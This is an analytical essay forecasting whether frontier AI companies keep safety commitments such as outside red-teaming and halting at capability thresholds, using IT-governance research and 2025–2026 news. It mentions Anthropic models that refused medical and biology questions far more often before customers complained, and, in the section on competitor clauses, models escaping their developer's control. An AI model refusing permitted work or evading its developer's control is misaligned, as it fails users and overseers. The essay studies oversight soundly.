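In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It gave few details, but said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

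The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

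Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule about confidential information while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An outsider can't tell which account is closer to the truth without knowing what the policy and the messages said and how the company treated other employees who made similar mistakes.

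The dispute suggests that OpenAI and some of its safety staff understood a rule differently. OpenAI considered its policies clear, while Korbak thought he was doing his job. Outside testing depends on employees knowing what they may tell the testers, so an interviewer could ask managers and researchers separately what employees may share with METR and who decides in doubtful cases.

The dismissals don't show that OpenAI released a model against its framework, or that other employees stopped raising concerns. To help check whether employees did stop, OpenAI could publish the number of safety concerns staff raised in the months before and after October. A fall would be hard to interpret if the company had also fixed many problems, but a fall only in anonymous reports would not fit the researchers' fear very well.

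### Staff doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six weeks later, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest internal models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

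Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

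Leaders at both companies had already acknowledged the danger in public. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Staff and executives therefore seem to agree on much of the problem, and the complaint is mainly about what executives will do when safety costs money. Reich and Benbasat's measure would not capture this disagreement because it did not include commitment.

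The report is strong evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies. It can't show how common they are, because worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist. It also doesn't identify a release that staff opposed and executives approved. The doubts might even reflect well on a company if its employees feel free to voice them, although people who speak anonymously to the press may have given up on arguing internally.

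As a follow-up, the company could state for each recent model whether any safety reviewer recommended against release or internal use, why, and who made the final decision. This would help more than further interviews about mood. Even a list without technical details would show whether doubts reach the people who can act on them.

### When safety staff adopt the product's goals

A critic could object that shared understanding is the wrong goal, because safety staff who work closely with the launch team may come to see delays as that team does and stop raising objections. Everyone would then agree about the rule, but it would be weaker.

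IT–business alignment research gives this objection some support. Reich and Benbasat's definition treats both sides equally, but much of their advice is about bringing IT staff closer to the business, by moving them into business units and changing their attitudes toward its needs and priorities. That makes sense for a supermarket's software team, because the software exists to serve the business, but a safety team sometimes has to oppose the business.

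Unit 10 shows how closeness can undermine a rule. Its business and IT staff understood each other very well, partly because they had spent five years building personal computer systems together in direct violation of corporate IT policy. The systems worked, and breaking the policy seems to have brought the team closer. A researcher who measured only understanding within the unit would have counted this as a success.

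In another chapter of Galliers and Leidner's textbook, Sabherwal, Hirschheim and Goles argue more generally that too much emphasis on alignment can narrow an organization's outlook and make it slower to recognize that it needs to change. Their argument concerns strategies and structures, but it applies at least as well to a team whose job is to notice when something is wrong.

However, keeping safety staff at a distance can reduce their influence. The director of systems in unit 4 was independent in that nobody interfered with him, but he had almost no influence. Gerow's results also suggest that knowing the business is associated with more influence over other executives. A sensible compromise is for safety staff to see the launch team's information and attend its meetings, while someone outside that team decides their pay, promotion and whether they keep their jobs. None of these studies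 tested that arrangement, so it remains a plausible guess.

A company can look for signs that its safety staff are yielding to pressure to launch by having each reviewer record a recommendation and the evidence for it before the launch meeting, then record any change and the reason afterward. When reviewers drop objections because of new test results or added safeguards, the meetings are working as intended. But if the only new information was the launch date, the company has a problem that its interviews about the framework would not reveal.

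## Testing the commitment against release deadlines and competition

A safety rule is easy for a company to follow when testing ends well before the launch, but much harder when the testers need two more weeks and a competitor has just released a comparable model. Researchers on IT–business alignment have studied a similar conflict, in which business units want new software sooner than the IT department can supply it.

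### When the IT department is too slow

Governance deviance is when business units bypass a company's official rules for technology decisions. For example, a marketing team might rent a cloud service on its own because the IT department would take six months to build something similar. *In the Need for Speed* examines when this happens and whether it harms the company. Johann Kranz of LMU Munich presented the study in February 2023, according to the University of Münster's talk announcement, *In the Need for Speed* (2023).

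The researchers contacted 500 companies in the United States, Britain and Germany, and got answers from both a business manager and an IT manager at 119 of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the business manager rated how much the unit needed IT to speed up work such as product launches, and how far the unit departed from the official rules at five stages of a digital project. The IT manager rated how well the IT department could deliver that speed. The average rating for deviance from the rules was 4.31, slightly above the midpoint, so deviance was not unusual.

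Subtracting one speed rating from the other would be the simplest way to measure the mismatch. But a company where both ratings are 6 would then look the same as one where both are 2. Polynomial regression avoids this by keeping the two ratings apart and adding their squares and their product, which lets the researchers fit a curved surface:

Deviance = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y² + e

X is the business unit's demand for speed and Y is the speed the IT department can supply, both counted from the midpoint of 4. The constant b₀ is the predicted deviance of a company at the midpoint on both, and e is whatever the equation fails to explain. The researchers estimated these coefficients:

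| Term | Coefficient | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.497 | Deviance rises with the demand for speed |
| Y | −0.132 | Deviance falls somewhat when IT is faster |
| X² | 0.078 | Too small to tell apart from zero |
| XY | −0.188 | Deviance is higher when one rating is high and the other low |
| Y² | 0.165 | Deviance rises toward both ends of the supply scale |

Take a company with a demand of 5.5 and a supply of 2.5, so that X is 1.5 and Y is −1.5. Its predicted deviance, relative to a company at the midpoint, is:

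0.497(1.5) − 0.132(−1.5) + 0.078(2.25) − 0.188(−2.25) + 0.165(2.25) = 1.91

The same calculation for the other combinations gives this picture:

| Situation | Demand | Supply | Predicted deviance, relative to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed shortfall | 5.5 | 2.5 | +1.91 |
| Both high | 5.5 | 5.5 | +0.67 |
| Unused speed | 2.5 | 5.5 | +0.03 |
| Both low | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.42 |

Deviance is by far the highest when the business wants more speed than IT can give. The researchers had also expected deviance to be equally low wherever IT's speed matched what the business wanted, but units under heavy time pressure went around the rules even when their IT department was fast. If the same holds for safety work, faster tests would make skipping them less tempting, but a tight launch schedule would still leave some temptation.

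The coefficient for demand is almost four times as large as the one for supply, but it may be somewhat inflated because the business manager rated both the demand for speed and the deviance, while a different person rated the supply.

### Breaking the rules and doing well

The researchers next split the companies into four groups at the median ratings. Among the 36 companies with a speed shortfall, more deviance went with better performance. The coefficient was 0.518 after they controlled for size, age, IT budget, country and whether the head of IT sat on the board, which is a fairly strong link if the coefficient is standardized. The link was weaker where demand and supply were both high (0.304) and disappeared where IT had more speed than needed (−0.070).

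This is weak evidence that breaking the rules improves performance. *In the Need for Speed* presents its two respondents per company as a protection against bias, but here the business manager alone rated both the deviance and the performance. A manager who admits to breaking the rules has a reason to believe that it worked. Gerow suspected that questionnaires inflate correlations when the same person rates both variables.

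The data also come from a single moment, so they can't rule out that successful units ignored the IT department because they had the money and standing to do so. Performance meant margins, return on assets and sales growth over the previous three years, so an undiscovered security hole would not have lowered a company's score.

The researchers think it would be naive to call deviance desirable. They recommend "disciplined" deviance, in which a business unit may go around the rules but has to tell the IT department each time. An AI company could do the same by keeping a dated log of every exception to its safety framework and who approved it.

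### Strong rules and large mismatches

Strict enforcement may not fully solve the problem. In *The Effects of Business-IT Strategic Alignment and IT Governance on Firm Performance* (2020), Thatcher, Chau and colleagues fitted a similar curved surface to data from 87 organizations that try to be first to market, and let its shape depend on how effective each organization's IT governance was. Organizations with effective governance were unlikely to struggle with a mild mismatch between business and IT strategy, but a severe mismatch could hurt them more.

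*In the Need for Speed* offers the explanation that committees and formal planning take time, so a company that insists on going through them can't quickly repair a large gap. The result is plausible but calls for caution, because a model of this kind usually estimates eleven coefficients besides the constant, which is many for a sample of 87 organizations.

### The prediction for safety commitments

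In an AI company, the release schedule creates the demand for speed, and the supply is how quickly staff can finish the tests and build the safeguards that the framework requires. If the two studies' findings also hold for AI companies, these companies will mostly keep the safety steps that fit the schedule and tend to skip, shorten or rewrite the rest.

The main difference from the IT case is that an AI company's leaders can amend the safety framework they wrote, whereas a marketing team can only work around the IT department's rules. The pressure may therefore show up in the framework's text before it shows up in the company's conduct. The study of 87 organizations suggests that leaders have the strongest reason to amend a strictly enforced rule once the gap is large, because the rule is then a very heavy burden, while it is a light one when the gap is small.

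The company may also gain from skipping the step, at least for a while, because it gets its product out sooner and much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. Its profits would therefore not show whether skipping the step was a mistake.

The prediction would fail if companies regularly held back models at real cost because they had not finished a safety step. Some companies have done so, and those cases need as much attention as the ones that fit the prediction.

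### Shorter tests

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety, down from several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

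Both accounts fit the facts. Automated tests can do in a day what took people weeks, but they help most with dangers people already know to test for, and the tester's point about GPT-4 concerned dangers nobody had yet found. The report relied on anonymous sources, and competition is only one possible reason for the cuts, but they are in the direction the prediction implies.

A commitment to report at fixed intervals can also become looser, with no change in its wording, when AI progress speeds up. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If that estimate also holds for dangerous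 abilities, the six months that Anthropic may leave between Risk Reports now allow as much progress as a full year did at the earlier pace.

### Rules that changed when they came due

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It extended the interval to six months in the new version of the policy because, it said, a short deadline leads to rushed, poorer tests. It also said the delay had allowed better tests.

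The three-day breach was trivial, and a company with bad intentions would be unlikely to publish it. In the same note, Anthropic admitted that some of the evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which supports the claim that the testers were short of time. But Anthropic could have kept the interval and hired more testers. Instead, it changed the rule to suit the testing, as predicted for a company under time pressure.

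The second change came on May 14, 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which it activated for the first time later that month. The earlier text had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor and listed it in its changelog, but the revision removed a difficult requirement just before the company would have had to meet it.

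### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks state in advance that a competitor's conduct can change the company's own duties.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is near | Loosen its restrictions substantially |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
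| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Make its own use of the framework's protections depend on theirs |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after confirming that the danger has changed and announcing the adjustment, as long as overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully |

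Anthropic's trigger changed from a rogue state being on the verge of causing a catastrophe to any developer crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards, which is much more likely.

The usual argument for these clauses is about marginal risk. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second company prevents little harm by withholding a similar one, and it loses customers to a less careful competitor. The argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse.

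Clauses that let a company loosen its safety standard after a competitor's release work badly for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, because every such model adds its own risk. If each of five models had an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A competitor's carelessness does not reduce the risk from the other four. The clauses also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standard, since its release triggers them.

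OpenAI's version is the easiest to check because it requires a public announcement. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard and only afterward cited a competitor as the reason, it would have broken the clause.

### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

Anthropic had committed to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. GovAI traces this commitment to the first version of the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which called for a temporary pause in training if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026.

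Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models came close to them, but the tests could not settle whether they had crossed. Biological tests in the laboratory took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

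Anthropic also argued that a lone pause could do harm, warning that if responsible developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *TIME* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

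The first reason only weakly supports the change. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it put the safeguards in place anyway. A company can keep doing that without giving up its promise to pause. The other two reasons are stronger, and both describe a gap between what the rule required and what the company could do while keeping pace with its competitors.

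The case fits the study of 87 organizations closely. Anthropic reports that it met the requirements for its current safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, and that the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. So the rule worked while the gap was small, and Anthropic changed it before reaching the levels where the gap looked very large. Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose, and outsiders can at least judge an open retreat more easily.

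The commitment that replaced the pause is weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *TIME* reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders consider the company to be ahead in the race and also think the risk of catastrophe is significant. Those leaders judge whether both conditions are met, and they would bear the consequences of a delay. The policy also moved many plans into a roadmap of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

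Critics took the change as proof that voluntary commitments are worth little. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Many also expected it to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

The claim sheet entry needs its own status, "withdrawn", with the date, because "broken" is not quite accurate. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows that it trained a model when the old rule required a pause, and it withdrew the promise before the promise came due. That is little comfort to anyone who joined the company or argued against regulation because of the promise. A commitment that a company can withdraw once it becomes expensive gives no protection in the situation it was written for.

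### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

Several companies have also held back models in ways that cost them time.

In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release of an OpenAI model whose weights anyone could download, days before the planned launch. He said the company needed more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were public. The model came out on August 5, about three weeks late.

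In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it could break into computer systems. Those organizations used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic lost about two months of general sales because of the restriction. However, the restriction also brought publicity for the model's power, and a June review by the research group Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. Anthropic therefore made a real commercial sacrifice, but its size is hard to measure.

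The largest case came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced several delays at once. News reports partly merged them, so they need separating:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Stronger security, and more work on making the model behave as intended |
| The general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
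| Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | Stronger monitoring and controls |

The first row comes from ABC News, and the other two from CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause in releases. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the training delay. He argued that six weeks was substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

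This is the best evidence against the prediction. Two of the three delays involve safeguards that were not ready, the same kind of shortfall that leads business units to go around the IT department. Anthropic waited even though its policy no longer required it to. Investors don't seem to have minded, since its shares rose 15.9% that day. A one-day price change is weak evidence, though, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and investors may have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be.

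Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason why competition need not push everyone toward weaker rules. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. This "Race to the Top" is plausible, and it is consistent with other companies following Anthropic in publishing frameworks. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

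The same essay rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei wants legislation that slows everyone, including rules that block training when safeguards lag behind. Anthropic's delays are partly an argument for such a law, which would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than waiting alone if it slowed every company equally. That gives Anthropic a reason to publicize the delays as widely as possible, though it doesn't make them less real.

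The cases support only part of the prediction. Companies have accepted delays of weeks or a couple of months at times they chose, but they have been much less willing to keep rules that could stop them for an unknown time while competitors carried on. The delays of November 2026 also have no stated threshold, so nobody outside Anthropic can say what result in January would count as satisfactory. The old commitment at least tied the pause to safeguards that the policy described.

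### Counting only the launches that tested the rule

A record of kept promises can be misleading if the promises rarely got in the way. The useful figure is the slack for each release, which is the time the schedule allowed for a safety step minus the time the step needed. Suppose a fictional company promises four weeks of testing for every model:

| Release | Weeks between the finished model and the planned launch | Slack | What happened |
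|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +2 | Four weeks of testing, launch on time |
| B | 4 | 0 | Four weeks of testing, launch on time |
| C | 2 | −2 | Two weeks of testing, launch on time |
| D | 1 | −3 | Four weeks of testing, launch three weeks late |

The company kept its promise for three of the four models, but doing so for releases A and B required no sacrifice. Only C and D tested the promise, and the company kept it for one of the two. If a competitor launched a similar model just before C but not before D, that may be relevant, but two releases can't show that the competitor was the cause.

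The planned launch date has to come from a document the company wrote before the test results arrived. Otherwise the company can change the date afterward and make a late launch look on time. Few companies publish such dates, but an embedded evaluator with access like an employee's, of the kind Anthropic has now let in, could record them as each model finishes training.

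## Deciding how far the findings carry over, with a worked forecast

Few launches have put a safety commitment under serious pressure, so anyone forecasting the next launch has to rely on research on ordinary companies. How far that research applies to AI developers depends on four differences between the two kinds of company.

### Harm to others instead of profit

Most studies of IT–business alignment measured what a company gained, such as profit or market value. A safety commitment exists mainly to protect people outside the company, and keeping it can cost money. The correlations of 0.27 and 0.56 between alignment and financial performance therefore can't be converted into a probability that a company will keep a safety promise.

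Keeping a promise may not prevent the harm either. Within hours of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A forecast should therefore cover only whether the company keeps its promise.

This difference makes a forecast less reliable, and it should lower the forecast for any promise that costs the company money. But some of the older research wasn't about profit. Harter and colleagues counted software defects, and Angst and colleagues counted breaches of hospital data, which mostly hurt patients. Both teams tested whether a policy or process changed the work, which is also the question for AI companies.

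A promise that requires a large sacrifice can also benefit a company indirectly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused some work in August. Several of the company's senior safety staff had already left.

### When the technical staff are the business

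*Aligning Alignment with Strategic Context* (2017), a literature review, criticizes research on IT–business alignment for assuming that business and IT are separate and that IT follows the business. That assumption fits AI companies especially badly because the people who train the models make the product, whereas an insurance company's IT department served the people who sold insurance. OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework when its models approached the top thresholds, so the technology was changing the policy.

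Executives at an AI company probably understand its technology better than the insurance executives Reich and Benbasat studied understood theirs. They are therefore more likely to know what a threshold means, which should raise the forecast. But safety staff are in much the same awkward position as the old IT department, and this could lower the forecast, because other teams need their work before a launch and may blame them for delays.

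Safety staff may lose disputes less often than the IT findings suggest, because the researchers who build the models can also object, and a company can't easily replace them. An insurer's IT staff rarely had that much leverage. Mills found that many employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI had doubts about releasing the strongest models.

### Many ordinary companies, a few unusual ones

Most of the older evidence comes from one-time surveys of many ordinary companies. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and those companies change quickly. They also copy one another, so five companies with similar frameworks aren't five independent cases.

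This makes any forecast less precise without pushing it up or down. The older research does include some studies that followed companies over time, such as Sabherwal and colleagues' study, which used ten years of data. In a small industry, an outsider can also examine every important case in detail, with dates, and doesn't need an average.

### Ciborra's criticism

Claudio Ciborra, an information systems researcher at the University of Bologna, doubted that IT–business alignment described anything managers did. His essay *De profundis?* (1997), whose title alludes to a psalm for the dead, recounts how the idea rose and faded within a few years. In 1994, academics and consultants met at a California resort and worried about how to measure alignment. In 1995, an IBM manager privately doubted that the research would lead anywhere, and IBM soon stopped funding it. In 1996, some of the idea's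 leading proponents won a prize for a paper that covered a closely related subject without using the term "strategic alignment".

Ciborra's explanation was that researchers had watched managers improvise, called the result "strategy", drawn it as a box, and connected it by a line to another box called "IT". They then tried to measure the strength of the line. In real companies, plans kept changing and managers improvised, which Ciborra called "tinkering". People also used the technology in ways nobody had planned. For example, one type of software for sharing knowledge openly could make employees fear that management was watching them. Ciborra compared alignment to the planned bridge between mainland Italy and Sicily, which engineers kept redesigning but nobody built, and whose shores earthquakes keep moving.

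In Ciborra's view, care made systems work. By care he meant the continuous attention of people who analyze what users need, build the system, train its users and adjust it as their work changes. When this goes well, people stop noticing the system, so good alignment may be hard to see in any document.

If Ciborra is right, a framework's text is a poor basis for a forecast, and the daily routines behind a promise matter more. Outside red-teaming has such routines. Staff arrange access for testers, fix the weaknesses the testers find, and check that the fixes still work in the next model. Hardly anyone at an AI company has practiced halting a model at a threshold. Ciborra's argument therefore implies that companies are more likely to keep promises about red-teaming than promises to halt, even leaving cost aside.

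The argument has weaknesses. It is an essay that draws on case studies, many of them Ciborra's own, and a sponsor's loss of interest doesn't show that an idea is false. Two much later works, Gerow's review and Sabherwal and colleagues' study, found that companies with a closer match tended to do better. Ciborra also concluded that it might be too early to abandon the concept.

A safety threshold is also more concrete than a business strategy, because a training run either continues or stops. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra might have reached its top threshold for cyberattacks, it had to work out many of the safeguards over the following weeks. That looks like tinkering, but the written rule mattered because it set when the work had to start, even though it left most of that work undecided.

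### Where the claim that most strategies fail comes from

A forecaster would normally start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. Business writers' claim that 50% to 90% of strategies fail looks like a convenient one. Cândido and Santos (2015), in *Strategy implementation*, tried to trace the claim to its sources. They searched research databases, consultancies' websites and national library catalogues, and sent more than 45 emails asking for missing studies.

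Several of the best-known figures fell apart:

- The 90% figure that many authors repeat goes back to articles by Kiechel in 1982 and 1984. These relied on interviews with academics, executives and consultants, and gave no details of the method.
- Kaplan and Norton wrote that 70% of strategies fail and cited Charan and Colvin. Charan and Colvin had estimated something else: of the strategies that fail, 70% do so because of bad execution.
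- Judson's figure of about 90% came from an earlier survey by Gray. Cândido and Santos recalculated the failure rate from Gray's results and got 51%.
- For figures of 70% from Prospectus and 80% from A. T. Kearney, both consultancies, they couldn't find a copy of the original study.

Most of the higher estimates of failure rates came from consultancies, which profit if clients believe strategies usually fail without help. Estimates for particular kinds of strategy ran from 7% to 90%. Newer estimates tended to be lower, which could mean that companies have improved or that researchers now measure failure differently.

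Voss studied 14 companies that had introduced new manufacturing technology. All got the technology to work, 86% became more productive, and 14% became more competitive. The failure rate is therefore 0%, 14% or 86%, depending on what counts as success.

The usual failure rates for business strategies can't serve as a base rate for safety commitments, mainly because of how failure is defined. Cândido and Santos count a strategy as a failure if a company didn't carry it out or carried it out with poor results. Someone judging a safety promise needs to know only whether the company carried it out. Companies also want their business strategies to succeed, but they may not want to keep a promise that delays a product.

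Cândido and Santos recommend that anyone estimating a failure rate describe the organizations, the type of strategy, the exact definition of failure, the method and its weaknesses. A forecast about a safety commitment needs the same details.

### What the record of AI companies offers instead

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety framework they promised. So 60% kept one of the easiest promises a company can make, including all the leading American developers. Wang and colleagues' average of 35% for red-teaming is less useful here because it includes companies that build no advanced models.

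There is almost no evidence on halts. In *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, Paganini (2026) described the slowdown as the first time an AI company had publicly slowed a model's development specifically over cybersecurity. Other delays had other causes or did not follow from a written threshold.

Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" shouldn't be counted as a model held back at a threshold, though it could pass for one. When Anthropic described the model in August 2026, it had no plans to release it, but it told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to release. Its staff were also using Model 2 heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

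### Forecast for outside red-teaming

The forecast covers the next flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, up to the end of 2027. The promise counts as kept if outside testers check the model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its general release and the company reports the testing.

This promise also helps the product. Outside testers find weaknesses that would embarrass the company or harm its customers, and the company can fix them before launch.

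The recent record is good. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other companies let British and American government testers and other outside groups evaluate models before release. Before Astra's release, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that government agencies and AI safety organizations would run tests, and the model's system card reports external attempts to get around its safeguards. A starting point of 90% seems reasonable.

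The wording of the commitment lowers the estimate a little, because OpenAI could skip a test without breaking its promise. In its 2025 framework, the company promises outside evaluation only if it thinks a model warrants it, and then "when available and feasible". The way the outcome is measured raises the estimate, because a short test by one contractor would count. Authority makes little difference, since nobody has to stop a launch for the test to happen. Time pressure lowers the estimate slightly, though it is more likely to shorten a test than to cancel it.

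A stricter version of the promise would require an independent body, such as a government institute, to check the safeguards in their final form. This would be much harder to keep. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said its own external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked the serious attacks they knew about. But the British institute couldn't run proper tests on that version, so the release meets only the looser promise. The final version often exists only shortly before launch, when there is the least time for testing. A 25% to 50% chance of keeping the stricter promise seems fair.

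### Forecast for halting at a threshold

The forecast covers cases in which a company says that a model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold at which the company's framework requires a halt. The promise counts as kept if the company stops all training of that model until it has set the required safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has such a rule. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The Astra case, which comes closest to testing it, unfolded over about six weeks:

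| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face hack in July | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Still had its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run under new requirements |
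| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Began releasing Astra, first to businesses |

The dates before September 3 come from OpenAI's own announcements, and the release date comes from Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the slowdown caused costly delays to the company's research, and estimates that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

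This was still not a full halt, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls after the two-week pause. The pause also followed the Hugging Face hack, in which Astra played no part, so it can't be attributed to the threshold. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level in the same announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient, so the rule no longer required a halt by the time it formally applied.

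OpenAI has a reasonable defense. The rule requires a halt only until the company has *specified* its safeguards, which could take days, and OpenAI acted before it was sure the threshold applied. But a rule is weak if a company can satisfy it by quickly writing a document. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the framework doesn't say how certain the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

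On the strict definition, the record is therefore zero halts in one case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from few cases, treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand:

Estimated chance = (times kept + 1) / (cases + 2) = (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 33%

The 95% range around that estimate runs from 1% to 84%, so a single case says very little. The remaining adjustments rest on judgment, and they should be small because the Astra case already reflects some of the same pressures:

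- Wording lowers the estimate most, because a company can remove a rule before it comes due, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment.
- Measurement lowers it because the company decides when a model has reached the threshold. It can wait until the safeguards are ready.
- Authority leaves it unchanged. OpenAI's leaders showed that they can stop a large training run, but the same people decide when to restart it.
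- Speed lowers it, as the study of business units and IT departments suggests. AI companies also face pressure from investors and customers.

Customer pressure already affects safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September models interrupted medical and biology questions 85% less often, after customers complained about refusals. More precise filters could explain some of that drop without any loss of safety, but a full halt offers customers no benefit.

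### The two forecasts together

All the figures below are judgments, including the adjustments. Another careful person could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | Outside red-teaming | Full halt at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point from the public record | 90% | 33% |
| Wording | −5 points | −10 points |
| Measurement | +5 points | −5 points |
| Authority | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | −5 points | −5 points |
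| Central estimate | 85% | 13% |
| Range | 75% to 95% | 5% to 25% |

A company is much more likely to pause *some* work on a model for at least two weeks than to halt all of it, and 50% to 75% seems a fair range for the probability of a partial pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, regards a partial pause as a good sign. She argued that a company needs to give itself enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, and that the length of the delay doesn't have to be fixed. That is a sensible way to judge safety, but it is less helpful for judging whether a company has kept a promise, because the company decides when it has had enough time.

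### What would prove the forecasts wrong

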